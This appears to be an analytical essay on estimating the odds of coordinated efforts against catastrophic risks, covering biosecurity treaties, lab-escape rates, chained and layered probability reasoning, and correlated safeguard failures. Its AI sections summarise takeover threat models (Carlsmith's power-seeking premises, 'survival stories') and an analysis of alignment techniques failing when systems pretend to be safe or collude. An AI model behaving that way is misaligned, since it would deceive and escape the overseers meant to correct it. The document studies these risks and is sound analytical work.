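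Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating over verification. A working group has been considering it along with six other topics, and after its August 2026 session it had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Until members agree on inspections, the absence of known violations is weak evidence of compliance.

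### Eradication and the campaigns that failed

Health agencies failed to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria before they succeeded with smallpox, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign. The malaria effort alone cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. People who argue that the world can unite against a common danger often point to this success.

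After those failures the WHO was reluctant to try again. In 1966 its member states approved a ten-year smallpox plan with a budget of $2.4 million a year. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60. The usual estimate of the full cost is about $300 million, most of it paid by the countries where smallpox was still spreading. The campaign also had serious setbacks. Bangladesh, for example, had been free of smallpox for more than a year when refugees returning from India brought it back in 1972.

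Smallpox remained the only human disease that anyone had eradicated when Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reviewed the campaign for lessons about malaria. The only other success is rinderpest, a cattle disease. The campaigns against polio and guinea worm are still unfinished, although guinea worm cases had fallen by more than 99% by the time of *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a review of elimination efforts. The starting probability for a new campaign depends on which of these an analyst counts:

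| Campaigns counted | Successes | Cases | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four before smallpox | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The same, plus smallpox | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| The same, plus rinderpest | 2 | 6 | 38% |
| The same, plus polio and guinea worm as failures so far | 2 | 8 | 30% |

Delegates who doubted the smallpox plan in 1966 were therefore being reasonable, even though it went on to succeed.

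A failed eradication campaign can still do a great deal of good. *Costs and impact of the Malaria Eradication Campaign in Colombia, 1957-1969* found a historic fall in malaria that saved considerable money. But Colombia could not sustain it, and after the campaign missed its goal, UNICEF, the US aid agency and other donors withdrew their support. An all-or-nothing goal can attract money at first, but if it is missed, donors may leave despite a large partial success.

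These campaigns differ from an agreement to restrain a dangerous technology in ways that push the estimate in both directions. Every country gained from the end of smallpox and none had to give up anything it valued, so there was little reason to cheat. Health workers could measure their progress by counting cases, and they already had a vaccine that needed no refrigeration. But eradication requires getting to zero everywhere, a higher standard than most treaties set. The 29% is probably too high for an agreement that rivals would want to break, and too low for one that only has to reduce a danger.

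### Scientists who hold back

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could safely resume. According to ORF Middle East, their guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the laboratory safety levels that countries now use.

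Asilomar succeeded in that scientists observed the pause, wrote rules and went back to work without a known disaster. It is less clear how much danger it averted, because biologists later concluded that most of the experiments were far safer than they had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules. As with the year 2000 problem, a good outcome could mean that the precautions worked or that the baseline risk was low. Asilomar also had no authority over the Soviet weapons programme, which was adopting genetic engineering at about the same time.

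Influenza researchers tried something similar in January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. Thirty-nine researchers agreed to pause for 60 days and then extended the pause to about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in December 2017, once it had a framework for reviewing proposals, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

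The government got the review process it wanted, but the process was not very open. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, it emerged in January 2019 that officials had approved new experiments without telling the public. The pause covered only American public money, so private funders and other governments could still pay for the work. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned that a long pause might move the research elsewhere.

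All three pauses held for roughly as long as their organisers wanted, which gives a starting probability of 4/5, or 80%. But the sample should also include attempts at restraint that failed. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos until scientists had settled the safety questions. Three years later one Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, broke that norm and announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Including this failure lowers the probability to 4/6, or 67%.

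In December 2024, scientists including two Nobel laureates warned against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things. They feared that people, animals and plants would have little immunity to mirror bacteria and that natural predators would not control them. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

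By October 2025, hundreds of scientists and other specialists had backed the call for safeguards, though the Carnegie Endowment said more work was needed to secure commitments from policymakers. Some discussions have left aside the question of a ban. More than 125 people attended a workshop on how governance might develop alongside the science, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

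International bodies and governments have since taken up mirror life. In July 2026 the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reported on statements about it by the United Nations, the WHO and the British government. The Carnegie Endowment has also convened an international working group to recommend ways to prevent the creation of mirror life. But GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, still called the field hypothetical.

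It is too early to judge this campaign because scientists think mirror life is at least a decade away, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. Nobody would have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without the warning, so its absence should not change estimates of whether the campaign works. Restraint is also easy while the work is impossible, so the campaign will not really be tested until a laboratory could make such an organism and has a reason to.

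The earlier pauses are a poor guide to that test. The Milo Way's blog post *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026) points out that the Asilomar moratorium ended once guidelines existed, while a ban on mirror life might have to last indefinitely. It also argues that mirror organisms offer much smaller benefits than recombinant DNA did, which should make abstaining easier. Forecasters can at least score sooner whether restrictions are adopted. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether any major international non-governmental funder will restrict mirror biology research, or require oversight of it, by the end of 2030.

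### Escapes from laboratories

In the summer of 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. She worked in the same building as a laboratory that studied the virus. Eradication had not removed the risk of infection from laboratories.

A year earlier, in 1977, an influenza strain closely resembling one that had disappeared in the 1950s began to spread around the world. Some scientists blame a laboratory accident and others a vaccine trial. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who led one of the two bird flu teams, writes in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that nobody knows what happened.

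The origin of Covid-19 is also in dispute, so research may have caused none, one or two of the pandemics since 1946. Over the 80 years to 2025, the rule of succession gives a yearly rate of 1.2%, 2.4% or 3.7% respectively, a threefold range in the base rate that comes from two unresolved cases.

Smaller accidents are much more common. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found published reports of 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. The largest escape came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where expired disinfectant led to 10,528 infections in 2019. Three others involved the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004, with one case each in Singapore and Taiwan and 11 in Beijing.

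These totals are minimums. About 77% of the infections were in the United States, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in safety. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. Neither total can be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many laboratories were doing comparable work.

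### From one laboratory to many

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the rate of laboratory infections from American records. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had reported four infections, and all registered laboratories together had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models of a contagious new influenza, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

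That looks small, but it accumulates across laboratories and years. If the yearly chance for each laboratory is p, the chance of at least one pandemic is 1 − (1 − p)^(laboratories × years). Over ten years this gives:

| Laboratories doing such work | If p is 0.01% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |

In 2017, the researcher Lynn Klotz counted fourteen laboratories working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports Klotz's estimate that these laboratories had a 15.8% chance of releasing a virus into the community over five years, and about a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would give 0.7% to 6.8% for the same laboratories and period. Most of the world's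 thousands of level 3 laboratories do much less dangerous work, so it would be a mistake to put their total number into the formula.

When p is uncertain, averaging its possible values before applying the formula overstates the chance of a pandemic. Suppose 100 laboratories work for ten years, and the two values of p are equally likely. The formula gives 9.5% for the lower value and 63% for the higher, so the chance of a pandemic is the average of these, or about 36%. Averaging the two values of p first would give 42%.

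Fouchier started from the same American records and reached a much lower figure. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection below one in 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's better equipment and training, then reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs, which left one infection in ten million worker-years. He also lowered the chance of onward spread by a factor of 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He estimated that, with ten workers, the laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Beard and colleagues cite both of these conflicting influenza estimates in their review.

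Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a yearly rate as high as about 0.15%, which is close to their own 0.2%, rather than the 0.05% that Fouchier inferred. They called his factor of ten arbitrary, and thought drugs and vaccines would make a worker five to eight times less infectious rather than 100 times. They added that the 0.2% already reflects vaccination and treatment in many laboratories, so Fouchier had counted some of the protection twice.

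Their most important objection is that one mistake can defeat several safeguards. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know what it contained. The sender's equipment, vaccines and quarantine rules do not protect people in the laboratory that receives it.

Fouchier has a good case that a specially designed laboratory is safer than an average one. But his figure is believable only if almost no accident can bypass the safeguards. If one in a thousand of the accidents behind Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate did so, the yearly risk would be at least one in ten million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure, even if the safeguards stopped every other accident.

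The US government commissioned a fuller assessment during its funding pause. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the chance that an American accident with this kind of research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then quadruples it, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide, or about 0.3% to 15% over twenty years. That is still a wide range. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), two members of the firm that carried out the assessment, called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

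These rates allow a rough estimate of the risk the funding pause avoided. The pause may have covered about 18 NIH projects. If each carried the risk of one laboratory in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, and all of them stopped for three years, the pause prevented 54 laboratory-years of work and avoided a 0.5% to 5% chance of a pandemic. This is an upper estimate, because researchers who already had funding were only asked to stop voluntarily. The risk also returned with the work that resumed in 2018, so much of the benefit was a delay unless the new reviews made the experiments safer.

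Better containment can lower the risk without stopping the research. Cohen and colleagues simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus resembling the original Covid-19 strain. With no routine testing, the infection grew into an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42% of runs. Weekly testing cut this to 20–30%, depending on test accuracy and how quickly infected workers isolated. Testing five times a week cut it to 12–19%. The model leaves out false positives, which would make frequent testing harder to sustain. The study is still unusually useful because it estimates how much a specific measure would reduce the risk.

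### What can be counted

Accidents, known treaty violations and finished campaigns leave records, even if incomplete, but attacks that a government considered and abandoned usually leave none. Historians have documents on President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme, but the Soviet documents remain secret. If more archives opened, researchers might find cases in which the Biological Weapons Convention changed a decision. For now, any estimate of its deterrent effect has to rest on judgement.

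| Event | Record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign eradicates a human disease | One of five finished campaigns | 29% |
| A temporary scientific restraint holds | Three of four | 67% |
| A permanent scientific restraint holds | No finished case | None |
| A laboratory worker catches a pathogen | Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | At least 0.2% per level 3 laboratory per year |
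| Research causes a pandemic | None, one or two since 1946 | 1.2–3.7% a year |
| Someone carries out a mass biological attack | None in 80 years | 0.6–1.2% a year |

The table has no row for violations of an unverified ban because the number of hidden violators is unknown. The two superpowers are a more useful comparison than the full list of members. The United States gave up its weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. This record gives very little support for expecting a rival power to obey a similar ban without inspections just because it has signed.

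The historical estimate for pandemics caused by research is higher than the modelled range of 0.016% to 0.8%. The models cover one kind of modern experiment, while the historical count covers all research and vaccine trials since 1946, including decades with much weaker precautions. The historical estimate also depends heavily on the rule of succession, which gives 1.2% a year even if research has never caused a pandemic. The modelled range is the better baseline for a proposal to restrict particular experiments. The historical rate better suits a broad effort to improve laboratory safety, but an analyst should lower it if today's laboratories are safer and raise it if many more of them now do dangerous work.

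## Breaking a plan into stages and safeguards

A new plan seldom has a close match in the historical record, but some of its parts usually do, so an analyst can estimate each part and combine the results. Most such estimates use two structures: a chain, in which the plan works only if every stage succeeds, and a set of layers, in which the catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails.

### A chain for an international agreement

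Suppose several governments want to limit a dangerous technology. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Chance, if the earlier stages succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Governments reach an agreement | 40% | 40% |
| The key states join | 60% | 24% |
| Inspectors can check compliance | 60% | 14% |
| The agreement holds | 70% | 10% |
| It reduces the danger as intended | 70% | 7% |

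The agreement has about a 7% chance of working, although each stage has at least a 40% chance of success. If a working agreement would halve a 10% risk, the proposal lowers the expected risk by about 0.35 percentage points. Help would matter most at the first stage. Making that stage certain would raise the agreement's chance of working to 18%, compared with 10% for making the last stage certain.

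Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. Suppose a forecaster instead judges each stage separately and gets the same five numbers by averaging over two equally likely cases, good and bad relations between the governments.

| Stage | Good relations | Bad relations | Average | If the earlier stages succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an agreement | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
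| Key states join | 90% | 30% | 60% | 83% |
| Compliance can be checked | 80% | 40% | 60% | 78% |
| Agreement holds | 90% | 50% | 70% | 89% |
| Danger falls as intended | 80% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The true chance is 18%, higher than the 7% obtained by multiplying the averages. If governments reach an agreement, the probability that relations are good rises from 50% to 87.5%, and every later stage becomes more likely to succeed.

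Success at one stage can also lower the chance of success at a later one. Governments may reach an agreement only by weakening it, which would make it less likely to reduce the danger. A forecaster estimating the last stage should consider the agreement that governments would sign, which may be very different from the one campaigners propose.

### How long chains mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an essay on this style of reasoning, reports that by late March Trump had passed four of them and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. A 50% chance of passing each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

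The 2% may have been reasonable in August, but Silver's 50% for each of the last two stages is harder to defend, because a candidate who had survived four stages was probably much stronger than he had looked at the start.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the essay quotes, seems to go too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the right answer for the route they describe, so the problems are in the inputs and in whatever the analyst has left out.

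People are often reluctant to call anything 90% likely, so they shift their estimate for each stage towards 50%. Lowering all five figures for the agreement by 10 percentage points cuts the product from 7% to 2.7%, and raising them by 10 points lifts it to 16%. Slightly underestimating every stage can therefore make a reasonable plan look hopeless.

Leaving out other routes to success has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 15% chance that companies would adopt equally effective safeguards on their own, whatever happens to the agreement. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then 21%. The agreement adds about 6 percentage points of that, slightly less than its 7% chance of success, because both routes might succeed.

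These errors have the opposite effect when the chain leads to catastrophe. Shading down every stage then makes the danger look small, and leaving out other routes makes it look smaller still. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six conditional estimates for the period to 2070:

- It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position (65%).
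- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith described this as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, because one could happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. With low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith put the overall risk above 10%.

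Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, set at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is a weaker check than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the figures consistent across versions. Shortening a chain also has a drawback, since a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

Being careful about conditions doesn't remove every problem. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reached a 2.6% risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals by listing five ways the world might escape:

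| Way to escape | Chance, if the earlier ones failed |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds such powerful AI | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% |
| Better alignment methods make it safe | 70% |
| People see a near miss and shut it down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and replied that each estimate already assumed the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, objects in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that anyone has imagined those worlds properly. Harms thinks the blogger relied on general uncertainty at each step, and shows that doing so can produce an alarming answer just as easily. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year they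 know nothing about, gets a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, including a gradual loss of human influence and enormous harm from one hostile system even if most are safe. The blogger had counted deliberate misuse separately, at 8%, which is three times the result of the chain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that we learn little about the total risk until someone has checked the alternatives.

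An analyst can also overdo the search for alternatives. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, so padding the list with routes that deserve only 1% would badly inflate the risk estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this. Guessing the total instead of multiplying is no safer. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them does.

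A sensible compromise is to estimate the outcome both ways and investigate any large gap. If a forecaster's gut estimate for the agreement is 25% but the chain gives 7%, the forecaster may have treated the stages as unrelated or overlooked how many things have to go right.

### Layers that fail together

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests protecting against AI risks with several independent, overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. Safety engineers compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but an accident happens only when the holes line up.

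Redundant safeguards are much more effective when their failures are independent. Three safeguards that each fail 20% of the time will all fail only 0.8% of the time if they fail independently. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a common cause, a single condition that defeats every safeguard at once. If each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, it must fail 11.1% of the time when the common cause is absent. Assuming those remaining failures are independent, the chance that all three safeguards fail is 10% + 90% × (11.1%)³, or about 10.1%.

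| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When the safeguards share a common cause of failure, adding a second nearly halves the risk, but five do no better than three. Testing each safeguard separately would show the same 20% failure rate whether or not they share a cause, even though the five-safeguard plan is about 300 times safer when they fail independently.

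For an international effort, the common cause might be a collapse in relations that ends inspections, cuts off the hotline and breaks the treaty within a few weeks. In a laboratory, it might be a mistake about what a sample contains, as in the American incidents that Lipsitch and Inglesby cited against Fouchier. If one condition can defeat every group's attempt, the same arithmetic limits what many groups can achieve by trying in parallel.

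The layers form a chain of failures, so each layer's probability of failure should again be conditional on the failure of the layers before it. With the common cause, the first safeguard fails 20% of the time. If it has failed, the second fails 56% of the time, and if both have failed, the third fails 91% of the time. By estimating how likely each safeguard is to fail when the earlier ones already have, an analyst can allow for common causes without modelling them separately.

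Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this approach to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years. In their model, humanity survives if science hits a barrier, if governments ban dangerous research, if powerful AI systems have goals that let people live, or if people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals don't. If each of these four layers has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each the risk is 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand.

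They say that the obstacles facing each layer are structurally independent, but concede some overlap. Strategic conflict between people and AI systems would make it harder both to give those systems safe goals and to oversee them. One layer's success can also weaken another. In one of their examples, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody sees a reason to ban further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Multiplying unconditional estimates would leave out both effects.

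The arithmetic also affects which safeguard a funder should buy. Suppose a plan has one safeguard that fails 20% of the time, and the common cause accounts for half of those failures. Adding another of the same kind lowers the joint failure rate to 11.1%. Adding a different kind that fails 40% of the time, but is immune to the common cause and independent of the first, lowers it to 8%, so it is the better purchase even though it is less reliable on its own.

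### Testing for independence

Researchers can run programs a million times to see which ones fail together, which they can't do with a treaty's safeguards. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used different models, agent systems and programming languages, and ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed a screening test. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

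Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on about 387 of the million inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 131, a reduction of about two-thirds. But if the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30% when the same model wrote every program in a group. Using different models helped, but failures were still far from independent.

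These percentages don't apply to treaties or alarms, which differ from each other far more than programs written to solve the same problem. But they do show that separate teams, tools and languages are poor evidence that failures will be independent if everyone started from the same instructions.

### Shared weaknesses in AI safety techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether techniques for making AI systems safe share causes of failure. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might cause them to fail. For each of the 49 pairs, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the condition gave the technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

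Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system that applies written principles, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker systems and uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Representation engineers look for activity inside a model that is linked to concepts such as honesty, and adjust it. The last technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals.

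| Condition | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in training turns dangerous in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Systems start pretending to be safe early in their development | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
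| Developers will not accept the technique's cost | 2 | 1 |

Scientist AI is the only technique that avoids the most common weakness, which is that safe behaviour can fail to carry over to new situations. The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that combined all three might therefore appear to have three layers of protection but have little more than one.

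Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ most from those three. Their main weakness is cost, so companies in a race may not use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects would be better placed to try them. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because in their table the two share only one weakness, dangerous behaviour in new situations.

Dung and Mai base their analysis on argument rather than tests, and call it exploratory and highly uncertain. Some of their judgements conflict. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they analyse. Nobody has shown that all the techniques can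 be combined. As far as Dung and Mai knew, for instance, debate had not been built into a highly capable general system.

The table's lack of probabilities is a larger limit for anyone estimating risk. Two techniques with five shared weaknesses that almost never matter may be less likely to fail together than two with one that is nearly certain to arise. Even if a condition arises, a technique exposed to it may still work. The analysis can therefore help someone choose a more varied set of safeguards, but not decide whether the common cause in the earlier calculation should have a probability of 1%, 10% or 50%.

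### When the whole analysis is wrong

Every result so far depends on the analyst having chosen the right structure and done the sums correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the supposition that the argument behind it is sound. The full risk also includes the possibility that it isn't:

overall risk = chance the analysis is sound × calculated risk + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed

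The plan with five supposedly independent safeguards had a calculated failure rate of 0.03%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this analysis is wrong, perhaps because the safeguards share a cause of failure, and that in that case they would all fail together 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 95% × 0.03% + 5% × 10%, or about 0.53%. That is roughly 17 times the calculated rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

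The correction matters much less when the calculated risk is already substantial. If the analysis had given 10%, and the risk were 20% if the analysis were flawed, the overall figure would be 10.5%. Model error could also lower an estimate of that size. But when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other answer is higher, so doubt about the analysis nearly always raises the estimate. Fouchier's estimate of less than one outbreak in 33 billion years is an extreme example of a figure that needs this correction.

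A 5% chance of error is not especially pessimistic for a long argument. Ord and colleagues examined a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. The analysis put the chance of producing a particle that might destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was meant to rule out.

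The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for survivorship bias. Two other researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a serious danger, but nobody knew that during those five years.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model and in the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Simple calculation errors are common too. Farnam Street gives an 86% chance that at least one part fails in an aircraft with 2,000 parts that each work 99% of the time. A failure is practically certain at that reliability, and 86% is the answer for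 parts that work 99.9% of the time.

A more ordinary example of a faulty risk analysis comes from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. In September 2008, an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above that of the worst accident an earlier study had considered credible (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*). The engineers then revised both the accident scenario and the protections.

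Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the problem that no analysis can exclude its own failure. This is their reply to the objection that such reasoning would forbid everything. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, has three parts. Physicists expect any such black holes to evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If that is also wrong, the survival of certain dense stars limits how fast a black hole could grow. All three parts would have to fail before the danger became serious.

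The hardest figure to estimate is usually the risk if there is a flaw. In the example with five safeguards, lowering it from 10% to 1% would cut the overall figure from 0.53% to 0.08%. An independent review could help more. If a second team also had a 5% chance of error and reached the same result, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25%, and the overall figure would fall to about 0.06%. But if both teams had assumed that the safeguards were independent, their agreement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

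## Whether more participants raise the odds

A new signatory, laboratory or funder can raise a coordinated effort's chance of success, leave it unchanged or lower it, although campaigners usually count each one as progress. The effect depends largely on how the participants' contributions combine.

### How contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other possibilities. In a best-shot problem only the strongest contribution counts, and in a weakest-link problem only the weakest does. The traditional case is called a total-effort problem.

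The economist Scott Barrett later sorted international problems in much the same way. Anomaly (2009) gives the main examples in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country with a suitable missile system could do it for everyone. Slowing climate change is a total-effort problem, because emissions add up and those of a country like Monaco barely matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it.

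A single plan can involve all three. In a pandemic, one good vaccine may be enough, the number of people vaccinated depends on the work of many countries, and one careless laboratory could release the next virus.

### When one success is enough

Suppose ten groups are looking for a way to make a technology safe, and each has a 10% chance of finding one. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

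But the groups may all depend on the same idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no current approach can work, and that otherwise each group independently has a 20% chance of success. Each group still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%. Adding more groups cannot raise it above 50%, because they all fail if no current approach can work.

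| Groups | At least one succeeds, if independent | At least one succeeds, if all current approaches may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

An eleventh group using the current approaches would add only 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success, while a group with an unrelated idea and the same 10% chance would add 5.5 points. The unrelated idea would still add more if its chance were only 3%. If all ten groups have tried and failed, the chance that the current approaches are hopeless rises from 50% to 90%, and the next group to try one has about a 2% chance of succeeding.

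Yang and Sandberg (2023) review studies of human groups in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. They conclude that how members interact matters more to a group's performance than their individual skill, and that groups tend to do worse when their members are very similar.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect. Groups of nine AI agents sent jobs to two services with limited capacity, and did best when most agents chose one service and a few chose the other. The experimenters gave the agents random numbers, either the same number for all nine or a different one for each. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, but the groups with different numbers completed markedly more jobs.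 Agents with the same number tended to make the same choice at the same time.

### When everyone has to succeed

Suppose a ban works only if every participant complies, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is about 60% with ten participants and 36% with twenty. For twenty participants to have the same chance of success as ten, each would need about a 97.5% chance of complying.

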